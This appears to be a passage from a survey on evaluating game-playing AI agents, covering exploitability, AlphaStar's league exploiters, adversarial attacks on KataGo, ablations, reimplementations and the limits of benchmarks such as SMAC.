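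In a StarCraft II game between two Protoss players, neither side has an advantage, so the value is again 0. If an opponent wins 70% of its games against the agent, the agent averages −0.4, so its exploitability is at least 0.4. Nobody knows the value of a game between Terran and Zerg, because one race may be slightly stronger. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard way around this, which is to add the agent's shortfall as Terran to its shortfall as Zerg. Any advantage Terran has over Zerg is an equal disadvantage for Zerg, so the two unknown values cancel.

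To find the exact best response, a computer has to go through every decision that could arise in the game. This is barely feasible for a form of poker with 10¹⁴ decision points and infeasible for another with 10¹⁶⁰. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ choices at each step, so seven actions already allow about 10¹⁸² sequences.

Researchers therefore approximate the best response. They freeze the agent, so that it becomes part of the environment, and train an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The true best response does at least as well as this opponent, so the opponent's result is a lower bound on exploitability. If the opponent fails to win, the agent may be hard to exploit, or the search may have been poor.

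Experiments by Timbers and colleagues show that a search can miss much of an agent's weakness. Their method combines a learned network with look-ahead. In a simplified form of poker, they tested the method on a player that calls every bet. They could calculate this player's exploitability exactly, and the method found only 69% of it. In chess, the method learned to beat an agent saved early in training, after 50,000 updates, but not the versions saved after 100,000 or more. The chess agent was still beatable, since even with look-ahead it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the search failed because the new opponent started from random play and never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from.

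Matches against strong players, even nearly perfect ones, can also hide large weaknesses in an agent, because a perfect player guards against losing but does not seek out the other side's mistakes. In Leduc poker, a very small card game, a nearly perfect opponent won only 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak agent.

Another drawback of exploitability as a measure of skill is that it ignores how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training an opponent needs to find a weakness, which would easily distinguish the two programs.

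### AlphaStar's exploiters

AlphaStar's developers made the search for weaknesses part of training. Vinyals and colleagues describe two kinds of exploiter. A *main exploiter* looks for weaknesses in the main agents, as follows:

1. It starts as a copy of the network that imitates people, so it can already play a reasonable game.
2. It plays against the current main agents. If it wins fewer than 20% of these games, it spends half its time on older versions of them, mostly ones near its own level, so that it wins often enough to learn.
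3. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches a time limit, the league saves a frozen copy of it.
4. It goes back to the imitation network and starts again, which encourages it to find a different weakness.

The main agents then train against the saved copies. The league picks many of a main agent's opponents with a probability proportional to (1 − *x*)ᵖ, where *x* is the main agent's win rate against that opponent and *p* sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With *p* at 1, an opponent that the main agent beats 30% of the time comes up seven times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. If the league chose evenly among hundreds of players, the main agent could keep losing to a rare but effective counter-strategy with little effect on its average win rate.

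A *league exploiter* plays against all the saved players and looks for a strategy that beats them all. The league saves a copy of the exploiter when it beats every player in more than 70% of games, or when it reaches its time limit, which is half that of a main exploiter. The exploiter then has a 25% chance of starting again. Main exploiters do not target league exploiters, so a league exploiter can rely on a strategy that is itself easy to beat.

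During training, the main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents did better against the 17 held-out test agents. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

This is plausible, but the first trend has another possible explanation. A main exploiter restarted from the imitation network after every attempt, while the main agents were never reset. The imitation network was far weaker than the final main agents, so late in training an exploiter had to close a much larger gap in general skill within the same time limit before it could exploit any particular weakness.

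The second trend has a different limit because the test agents followed hand-picked strategies and did not train against the finished main agents. They were therefore not optimized against AlphaStar's greatest weaknesses, as a best response would be. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which evaluates StarCraft II agents trained from recorded games, similarly measures an agent's worst result against a fixed set of reference agents. This measure would match exploitability only if the set contained every possible strategy, including every random mixture.

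An attack from outside would be a harder test than the league. An outsider could keep attacking one frozen agent for as long as necessary, while the league's exploiters had to learn against a changing target. The exploiters also began with human-like play, and training penalized agents for drifting away from it. This helped them win early games but made them less likely to discover strategies that no person would try.

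A league may also contain too little variety to be a good test. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's training method for Zerg with far less computing power, processing training data at about one thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league built only a few types of unit. A main agent could beat every opponent in such a league and still be unprepared for ordinary strategies.

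Han and colleagues responded by starting some exploiters from networks that were each trained on human games selected for a particular unit or strategy. After 57 days of training with this and other changes, their agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. This is good evidence that the agents were strong, but none of the four played more than 13 games, so the agents may still have had exploitable habits.

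### What the Capture the Flag testers found

The two professional testers who practised against DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents won consistently on one fixed map, but won only a quarter of the games when the map kept changing. Jaderberg and colleagues report that, to win on the fixed map, the testers played exploratory games to study the agents' preferred routes, mapped those routes, and coordinated their flag captures to avoid them.

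The Capture the Flag agents had predictable habits, and two attentive testers could exploit them because the map stayed the same. Dota 2 is always played on the same map, and StarCraft II's ladder uses a small set of maps at a time, so a regular opponent of OpenAI Five or AlphaStar would also see the same situations repeatedly. But some of the Capture the Flag agents' weakness may have come from playing on a map they had never seen, whereas OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had trained on the maps they played.

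### Winning without playing well

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) found that, in games between simulated robots, an opponent does not have to be strong to beat a strong agent. An *adversarial policy* wins by making a particular opponent play badly.

In one of the games, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned through self-play, and the blocker won 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues then kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The new blocker won 86% of the time, even though it lay twisted on the ground and never stood up.

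To find out why, they gave the runner a false, unchanging reading of the blocker's position. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but it beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games. So the adversary had been winning because its posture produced observations that led the runner's network to choose bad actions, not because it physically stopped the runner. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

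The attack was less reliable in a sumo game, where strange behaviour is harder to use because a robot loses if it falls. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three opponents fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The attacks also worked less well on four-legged robots, because their observations contain fewer numbers for an adversary to manipulate.

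Further training against the adversary protected the runner from it. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found another adversary that worked, this time by physically getting in the runner's way.

These robots did not move as well as people do, so the result could reflect poor play. A more convincing test needs an agent that is clearly better than any human.

### The attack on KataGo

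KataGo is a Go program that combines a neural network with look-ahead search and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose it as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

Their adversary started from random play. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When choosing a move, the adversary looked ahead using KataGo's own network to predict the replies. This required being able to run that network on any position, but not seeing its parameters. To avoid the problem that had stopped the chess search, Wang and colleagues began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

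The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary had more points under the scoring rules for computer Go. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar trick against their own Go agent, in final positions that human players would have scored as wins for the agent. After Wang and colleagues added a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

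They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a real weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

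Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary, so its wins against KataGo point to a specific weakness in KataGo rather than to greater overall skill at Go.

People could use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a program. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the method against several strong Go programs. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

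In July 2026 the top-ranked Go professional, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a head start of two stones, which the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that in the deciding game Shin also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and that Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99% at the start. Shin won that game through a calm contest for territory. The match shows roughly how large an advantage the best human needs against KataGo in normal play, but it is not evidence of a hidden flaw. An agent's ordinary strength has little to do with how exploitable it is, since the earlier expert won after giving KataGo nine stones, while the world's best player received two and still lost a game.

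### Defences that worked only in part

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new versions, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

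Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The second defence consisted of nine rounds of training an adversary against the current program and then training the program against that adversary. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how well new attacks worked against these defences.

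| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defending program | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | Stone-gift trick | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
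| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary trained afresh | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the stone-gift trick, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table use rings of various shapes. The differences between these rings are minor to a person, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

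The defences had some effect. The attacks required more computation, and the fresh adversary almost stopped winning when the defending program searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. But an attacker can usually adapt with much less computation than it took to train the program, and the fresh adversary needed less than 5% as much.

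The nine rounds resemble AlphaStar's league and give two reasons to be careful with AlphaStar's internal results. First, the final program in the experiment beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, yet a new one could still beat it. Second, an adversary's poor results may not mean that its target has become better at defending. In three rounds the adversary did rather badly against its target, but the last adversary later beat those same targets, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had just got stuck. AlphaStar's main exploiters could have become less successful for the same reason.

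The league, however, probably exposed its main agents to a wider range of strategies than this experiment's nine variations on a ring. Its exploiters repeatedly started again instead of building on the previous attack, and nine of the twelve agents in training were exploiters of some kind.

### Whether real-time agents have similar weaknesses

The main reason to expect such weaknesses in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five is that training only prepares an agent for situations that its practice opponents create. KataGo rarely had to defend a large ring, because copies of itself did not attack one. Tseng and colleagues suspect for this reason that self-play causes the weakness, after finding that a different type of network did not help. OpenAI Five also trained entirely through self-play, and one team in its public event beat it ten times in a row.

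Real-time agents may be even easier to exploit. Search gave KataGo some protection, and neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five searches during play. They also receive far more information at each step than the robots did, which may give an adversary more to manipulate. Because information is hidden in StarCraft II, predictable play is a weakness. A perfect Go player could make the same move in the same position every time, but an opponent who knows what a StarCraft II agent usually builds can prepare for it without scouting.

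There are also good reasons to doubt that similar attacks would work in real-time games. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they name AlphaStar's league among the methods that may be more robust than plain self-play. Strange behaviour also puts a player at a disadvantage in a real-time game, as it did in the sumo game. A player who neglects the economy to confuse an agent will soon have a smaller army, and the agent can win without understanding what the opponent was trying to do. An attack also has to work despite small differences in timing between games, though this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the ring attack is a general plan that people can adapt, not a fixed sequence of moves.

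Long records against people, such as the 256 games that the top player Mithraaaa played against the Generals.io agent, provide some evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. But people can miss weaknesses because they tend to try strategies that would work against other people. KataGo had a much longer record against people, and a trained adversary still found a weakness that those games had not exposed.

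*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment with several training methods for a competitive two-player game. The experiment froze each method's finished agent and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. An agent trained only in the single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all the agents from two-player methods, which included league training. However, every agent eventually lost more than half its games to the opponent trained against it.

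So league training reduced exploitability in that game without removing it. Supporting the thesis that none of the agents came close to perfect play requires knowing how often the new opponents won, because a 95% win rate would show a serious flaw, while 51% would show very little. It would also help to know whether these opponents lost to weaker players, as KataGo's adversary did, or were better at the game than the agents.

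No outside group seems to have published a comparable attack on AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. Such an attack would need many thousands of games against a frozen copy of the agent. DeepMind released AlphaStar's ladder games, pseudocode and network settings, but its list of published material does not include the trained networks. Han and colleagues did release the trained parameters of TStarBot-X, so anyone with enough computing power could try the KataGo experiment on a StarCraft II agent that has beaten expert players.

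## Changing the training or the game one part at a time

Researchers use *ablations* to find out which part of the training made an agent strong, because match results alone cannot show this. In an ablation, they remove or change one part of the system and measure the effect. They can also change the game, for example by adding a map or a hero, to see how well the agent's skill transfers. Repeating the full training of AlphaStar or OpenAI Five for every question would cost too much, so most of the evidence comes from smaller and shorter runs.

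### What AlphaStar took from human games

Vinyals and colleagues used the same simplified setting as in their tests of action limits and opponent selection: one map, Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters. Each agent trained for 10 billion steps. At the roughly 50,000 steps per second that AlphaStar's system processed for each agent, this takes a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the full league. The Elo ratings come from games against 57 test agents and are on the same scale as the ratings in those tests.

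| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for drifting away from that network | 1,400 |
| The same, plus summaries of human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale the built-in Very Easy opponent is rated 418, so the agent trained without human games was weaker than a program meant for beginners. Starting reinforcement learning from human play added only 84 points to imitation alone. DeepMind gained another 380 points by also penalizing the agent for drifting from human play. The penalty probably keeps the agent from giving up strategies that it plays badly at first.

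The agent rated 149 had two days of training, so its rating does not prove that an agent can never learn StarCraft II without human games. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without recorded human games, but it trained for ten months and had a detailed list of rewards.

The ablation weakens the claim that AlphaStar discovered its strategies. Its opening build orders and choice of units came largely from people. It then learned through reinforcement learning which of these win and how to carry them out, and this raised its ladder rating by more than 2,000 points. AlphaStar may also have found new strategies, but showing this would require finding a plan in its games that is missing from the human ones.

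Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, make such a claim for their StarCraft II agent, which learned much as AlphaStar did. They write in their summary that it found strategies unseen in human play. Later, citing feedback from its opponents, they make the weaker claim that these strategies are rare in human games.

An agent may not need very many human games. Wang, Song and colleagues trained networks to imitate human players using 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 games, and all three peaked at a win rate slightly above 70% against the built-in opponent Elite. The largest set helped only when the network also learned from more examples at each update. *AlphaStar Unplugged* reports that a tenth of its 2.8 million recordings, each showing one player's side of a game, worked almost as well as all of them. Both results concern imitation, and a league that has to learn many different strategies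 may benefit more from a large collection.

### Hidden information during training

During training, AlphaStar's value function received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. To measure the effect, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents against a fixed mix of ten early exploiters. The agent won 82% of its games on average when the value function received the opponent's observations, and 22% when it did not.

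The gap is so large because of credit assignment. Suppose the agent's army looks healthy, but the enemy has one twice as large hidden in the fog. A value function given only the agent's side predicts an even game. When the agent then loses the battle, training discourages whatever it did just before, although the mistake came minutes earlier. A value function given both armies predicts the loss sooner, so training discourages actions closer to the mistake.

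Giving the value function the opponent's observations during training did not let AlphaStar see through the fog during matches, because AlphaStar does not use the value function when it plays. The method is not necessary in every game, since OpenAI Five beat professionals at Dota 2 without it. Berner and colleagues still call it a promising direction for that game.

An experiment with memory had a more surprising result. *AlphaStar Unplugged* compared imitating agents by their win rates against the same built-in opponent:

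| Type of memory | Win rate |
|---|---|
| LSTM, the type AlphaStar uses | 70% |
| None | 84% |
| Transformer | 85% |
| Transformer, trained twice as long | 89% |

The agent without memory was worse than the LSTM agent at predicting what people would do, yet it won more often. This is weak evidence that memory does not matter in StarCraft II, since the built-in opponent follows a few handwritten plans and a player can beat it without remembering much. The experiment does show that a network with memory may not use it well, and that an agent that imitates people better does not always play better.

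### How far ahead OpenAI Five's rewards reached

Berner and colleagues convert OpenAI Five's discount factor γ into a *horizon*,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the time between actions, 0.133 seconds. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a reward six minutes away counts for 14% of its value. With a horizon of 12 minutes, it counts for 61%.

Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons produced higher win rates up to the longest ones they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. They conclude that training could correctly credit actions whose rewards came that much later. The agent need not have planned ahead, since it may have learned habits that help later, such as collecting gold instead of chasing a weak enemy.

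The longest horizons may not have been necessary. OpenAI Five ended its training with a horizon of 840 seconds, but OpenAI's second agent, Rerun, surpassed it with 360.

### More heroes

To estimate how much supporting more than OpenAI Five's 17 heroes would slow training, Berner and colleagues compared early training with different numbers of heroes. With 80 heroes, an agent learned about 0.8 times as fast as with 17, so it needed about a quarter more training to reach the same rating.

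This drawback looks small, but the test was narrow. All the rating games used the smallest pool, which had five heroes, so they did not measure how well the agent played the other 75. The experiment also covered only early training, and early results may not hold later. For example, when Berner and colleagues varied how much the five heroes shared their rewards, heroes that shared nothing learned fastest at first, but heroes that shared some soon overtook them.

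OpenAI had tried to expand the hero pool before the match with the world champions. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the agent played the new ones at roughly the level of a 95th-percentile Dota player. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level in time. OpenAI did not know whether the network was too small, the practice opponents were badly chosen or the agent needed more training with the new heroes.

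A larger pool would also have made OpenAI Five's method of choosing heroes impractical. The system calculated its chance of winning for every possible pair of teams in advance, then picked the hero that left the opponent with the least useful reply. There are 4.9 million pairs of teams with 17 heroes, but about 2 × 10¹⁶ with all 117 of the game's heroes. Irpan (2019) pointed out after the match that the full game would therefore require a learned drafting method.

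### Rerun and the meaning of a victory

OpenAI Five's developers used a process they called *surgery* to keep its learned parameters whenever they changed the network or the rules. After the match with OG, they trained another agent, Rerun, from scratch to measure how much time surgery had saved.

Rerun took two months and used 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with OpenAI Five's 770. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) It was rated 245 after 33 days and 258 after 42, by which time it had passed the version that beat OG, which was rated 254. By the end, it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI stopped there because it had only wanted to reproduce the earlier result, but Berner and colleagues believe that Rerun would have kept improving.

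Rerun thus needed about 20% of the computation, but nobody could have built OpenAI Five for 20% of the cost, because Rerun started with the code, rewards and training settings that the first project had worked out. The figures also count only the computation that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of spending.

The agent's 2–0 victory over the champions, OG, did not show how much better the method could make it. Even small changes could still improve the agent. While investigating a failed surgery, a developer found that setting 128 of its learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version.

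Progress below the threshold was just as steep. According to OpenAI, the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost two games at The International eight months earlier. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to eight times as much training computation, which suggests that the two losses did not show a limit of the method.

Rerun's 98% win rate was against OpenAI Five and doesn't measure how well it would play against people. Both agents learned by self-play under the same rewards, and Rerun may have been especially good at beating OpenAI Five's style. Rerun's training began after OpenAI had closed its public event, so the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row could not try its approach on Rerun.

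It is also unclear why Rerun became stronger. It avoided surgery, but it also followed a simpler schedule of training settings, and there was only one run of each kind. Berner and colleagues note that the agent trained through surgery stopped improving at a lower level. Behavior learned in earlier versions of the game may have held that agent back, but testing this would require comparing runs that differ only in the use of surgery.

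### New patches, maps and teammates

Blizzard and Valve regularly release *patches*, updates that change the strength of units and heroes or add new ones. The developers of OpenAI Five moved it to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before it played OG, and trained it further on that version. Its success shows that they could update the agent quickly, but not that it would have played well without the extra training.

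Larger changes needed more care. When the developers first let the agent decide when to buy back a dead hero, it used the option badly, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games in which every player misused it. They solved this by giving the agent this choice in only a few training games at first, then slowly increasing the share. They avoided another difficult change by removing the hero Lich from the pool after a patch altered him significantly.

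AlphaStar had a mild version of this problem because it imitated games from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 of StarCraft II but played on the ladder in version 4.9.3. DeepMind did not measure the effect of this difference separately. It avoided the harder test of new maps by having AlphaStar play only on the four maps that remained from the earlier set. AlphaStar's rating therefore applies to familiar maps, and the ladder games do not show how much weaker it would have been on others.

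Wang, Song and colleagues tested their agent, StarCraft Commander (SCC), on a map missing from its training games. After imitation alone, SCC won less often there than on two familiar maps, but it still played fairly well. The opponents in this test were built into the game and would not deliberately exploit an agent's poor knowledge of the terrain, as a strong human player might. The researchers also report that SCC's later league training, on one map with one race, carried over to other races and unseen maps.

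OpenAI also tested OpenAI Five with human teammates. The agent had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but it could play in a team with people without further training. Testers said they felt supported by it, and OpenAI was surprised that it worked so well. These are impressions, and measuring the agent's skill as a partner would require comparing the results of mixed teams with those of equally strong human teams.

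### Rebuilding AlphaStar with less computation

Several groups have built agents with AlphaStar's combination of imitation and league training. The table compares four of them. The third column gives the number of steps per second that one main agent learned from.

| Agent | Race | Steps per second | Results against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (final) | All three | 50,000 | Ladder ratings of 5,835 to 6,275 |
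| SCC | Terran | 800 | Won every match, including 2–0 against each of two professionals |
| TStarBot-X | Zerg | 6,700 | 35–1 against four expert players |
| ROA-Star | Protoss | 11,000 | 35–30 against four professionals |

The three later agents show that strong play does not require DeepMind's computing budget, at least in a narrower version of the game. TStarBot-X and ROA-Star played people only when both sides used the same race. SCC and TStarBot-X also played without a camera, like the first version of AlphaStar. None of the three played anonymously on the official ladder, so their results do not directly confirm AlphaStar's rating.

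TStarBot-X's record is less impressive than it looks, because 24 of its 36 games were wins against two Master players who, according to Han and colleagues, did not specialize in Zerg. Its 11 wins and one loss against the two Grandmasters, who did play Zerg, are more informative.

Han and colleagues first built a copy of AlphaStar's league that settled on one or two early attacks. They think this was partly because their imitation-trained network was much weaker than DeepMind's, so the exploiters could not catch up with the main agent after each restart. They then let some exploiters continue from earlier ones and added six handwritten rules, such as preparing for aircraft after seeing one. The successful agent therefore relied on more human knowledge than AlphaStar's method.

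They also found that showing the network rare commands more often during imitation, a detail the AlphaStar paper barely discusses, raised its win rate against Elite from 68% to 85%. In recorded games, a few common commands greatly outnumber the rest.

ROA-Star had the most demanding matches. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues had it play 20 games against each of three professionals, and it scored 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. It also beat herO, then ranked second among Protoss professionals, 3–2. Overall, it won 54% of these games, with a 95% range of about 42% to 66%. Huang and colleagues call the agent superhuman, but it was roughly as good as these professionals. That is still impressive because they had time to learn its habits.

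When Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses in the main agent. DeepMind had taken its exploiters' falling success as a sign of robustness, but this result suggests that the exploiters got worse at searching for weaknesses. Huang and colleagues add that in the published ladder games, Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the *cannon rush*, an early attack with defensive towers built near the enemy base. DeepMind's 17 held-out test agents had included a cannon rush, so doing better against these agents did not protect AlphaStar from people who used the same idea.

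For ROA-Star, Huang and colleagues assigned some exploiters particular human strategies to try. They also trained the agent to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded it for scouting that improved the prediction.

The evidence for DI-star, a Zerg agent from SenseTime, is weaker. SenseTime announced that the agent had reached the level of top professionals after five weeks of training, but this is the company's own assessment, not a controlled test. According to the project's description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the trained agents and training code are available for download, so outsiders can test the claim. SourcePulse's *DI-star by opendilab* recommends running the agents on version 4.10.0 of the game, which avoids the problem of later patches.

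*AlphaStar Unplugged* examined how strong agents could become by learning from 1.4 million recorded human games, without any practice. The best three won at least 90% of their games against a version of AlphaStar's original imitating agent that played all three races. However, the best new agent was rated 1,578, only 33 points above DeepMind's stronger imitating agents, which had a separate network for each race and extra training on games by top players. The final AlphaStar was rated 2,968 on the same scale, so the best agent without practice would be expected to win about one game in 3,000 against it. AlphaStar's ablation shows how much it depended on human games, but most of its final strength came from playing.

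Results remain modest with much smaller budgets. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes agents that learned the full game on one map in a few days and could compete with some built-in opponents. One agent trained only against an easy opponent was also moderately effective against a harder one.

All these projects test one-on-one play, although StarCraft II supports up to 12 players (*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, 2025). Testing agents in team games would show whether league training still works when an agent must also cooperate with partners who play differently.

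## Standard benchmarks and how their results are reported

Few research groups can train an agent for weeks, hire professionals to play against it, or arrange a test on an official ladder. Most instead use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that anyone can download and run. The tasks are small battles, simplified games, or full games against the game's built-in computer opponents. Benchmarks let groups compare their methods, and one computer can play thousands of test games. But an agent may score well because of some feature of the task that nobody meant to test.

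### Small battles and simplified games

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues released in 2019, became the usual benchmark for teams of cooperating agents. It consists of short StarCraft II battles without bases or an economy, so it tests only how well agents control units in a fight, for example by concentrating fire on one target. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the built-in computer opponent controls the other. Each agent sees only what lies within a fixed distance of its unit. At each step it can stop, move in one of four directions or attack a particular enemy. In one scenario, three ranged and five close-combat Protoss units fight an identical army.

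Santiago Ontañón created microRTS in 2013 as a small game that keeps the whole structure of a real-time strategy game. Players gather a single resource and produce a few types of buildings and units, on grids as small as 8 by 8 cells. In *Gym-µRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in about 60 hours on one machine with a single graphics card. The agent could beat every program they tested from earlier microRTS competitions, but only on the one map it had trained on.

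### Winning without seeing the battle

After a few years of progress, the best methods won almost every game in many SMAC scenarios. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, asked whether agents need to respond to what they see to get such scores. They trained policies in the usual way, except that each agent chose its actions using only the current time step and a label for the unit it controlled. Such a policy is *open-loop*, meaning its actions cannot depend on what happens in the battle, such as where the enemies are or whether its own unit is about to die.

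In many SMAC scenarios, these blind policies still won a meaningful share of their games, because every game of a scenario began with the same units in the same places and the built-in opponent behaved much the same way each time. If enemy number 3 always comes within range at step 12, for example, an agent can learn by trial and error to move left for eleven steps and attack that enemy on the twelfth. Such a fixed sequence of actions works as long as the battle hardly varies.

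Because blind policies do well in these scenarios, a high win rate there is not evidence that an agent uses its observations, though ordinary agents may still use them. SMAC was meant to test how agents cope with partial observation, and a policy that observes nothing should fail such a test. In the scenarios where the blind policies failed, agents must need some information about the battle, but they may not need to remember anything or work out what is hidden.

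For the new benchmark, SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues made three changes:

- The program draws the unit types at random for each battle. A Terran team, for instance, consists mostly of two kinds of soldier, with an occasional flying medic.
- The starting positions are random too. In some battles the two armies face each other, and in others the enemy surrounds the agents' team.
- Units see and shoot as far as they do in the real game. In the original SMAC, these distances were the same for all units.

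Agents now face test battles they never saw in training, so a memorised sequence of orders no longer works well. Ellis and colleagues also added an optional mode that makes partial observation matter more. In this mode, the first agent to spot an enemy always sees it, but its teammates may not, even at close range. Agents that can't see the enemy have to infer its presence from their teammates' behaviour.

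Running a blind policy takes little extra work, and the same check would be useful for full games. Without it, a good score against a predictable opponent may reflect only a fixed, well-timed sequence of actions.

### Built-in opponents as a yardstick

*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for human StarCraft II players. Its comparison games, which people played without the assistant, give an idea of how much skill it takes to beat the built-in opponent. Four novices, four intermediate players and four experts each played three games against the opponent at level 6 of its ten difficulty levels. The novices won none of their 12 games, the intermediate players won seven and the experts won all 12.

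Results against Level 6 can thus separate beginners from experienced players, but they can't be used to rank the experienced ones. The weakest of the four experts, who had an MMR of 5,005, and AlphaStar's final Protoss agent could both win every game against the built-in opponent. But if the expert's rating is comparable with those from AlphaStar's ladder test, the expert would beat the agent only about once in 80 games.

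Researchers do not agree on what to call the difficulty levels. Ma and colleagues call level 6 "Very Hard", but Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, call it "Harder" and use "VeryHard" for level 7. They compare their agent with an earlier one that used GPT-3.5, and list its win rate of 8.33% under "VeryHard". Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, list the same figure under level 6, so at least one of the two comparisons seems to involve the wrong opponent.

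Wu and Hu's own experiments come close to repeating the SMAC problem in full games. Their agent, EpicStar, combines a language model with a memory of earlier games. They filled the memory with records of five games that a program with handwritten rules won against levels 6 and 7. In a new game, EpicStar looks up what that program did at the same game time, favoring records of similar situations, and can repeat the recorded action. The language model occasionally adds its own actions.

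In an ablation, Wu and Hu switched off the language model's additions, so the agent relied on the recorded actions alone. It still won 60% of its 40 games against level 5, compared with 67.5% for the complete agent. Against level 6 it won 17.5%, compared with 30%. Chance could easily produce either gap. The reduced agent still compares situations, but most of EpicStar's success against level 5 apparently comes from the five recorded games. The win rate is therefore a poor measure of the language model's strategic ability.

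### Few training runs and wide intervals

An agent's win rate is uncertain partly because it plays a limited number of test games. A claim about a training *method* is subject to further uncertainty, because repeating the training with a different random seed produces a different agent, which may be much weaker.

Suppose a group trains five agents by the same method and tests each in 1,000 games. They win 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 20%, an average of 66%. With 1,000 games, each agent's win rate is known to within about 3 percentage points, but the agents differ so much that the average has a standard error of 15 points. If another method averages 76% over five similar runs, it may be no better. To find out, the group would need to train more agents, because even a million test games per agent would only measure the existing agents more precisely.

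For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran several published methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Earlier papers had typically used a handful of runs, and some of their comparisons turned out to be unreliable because the differences could have been due to chance.

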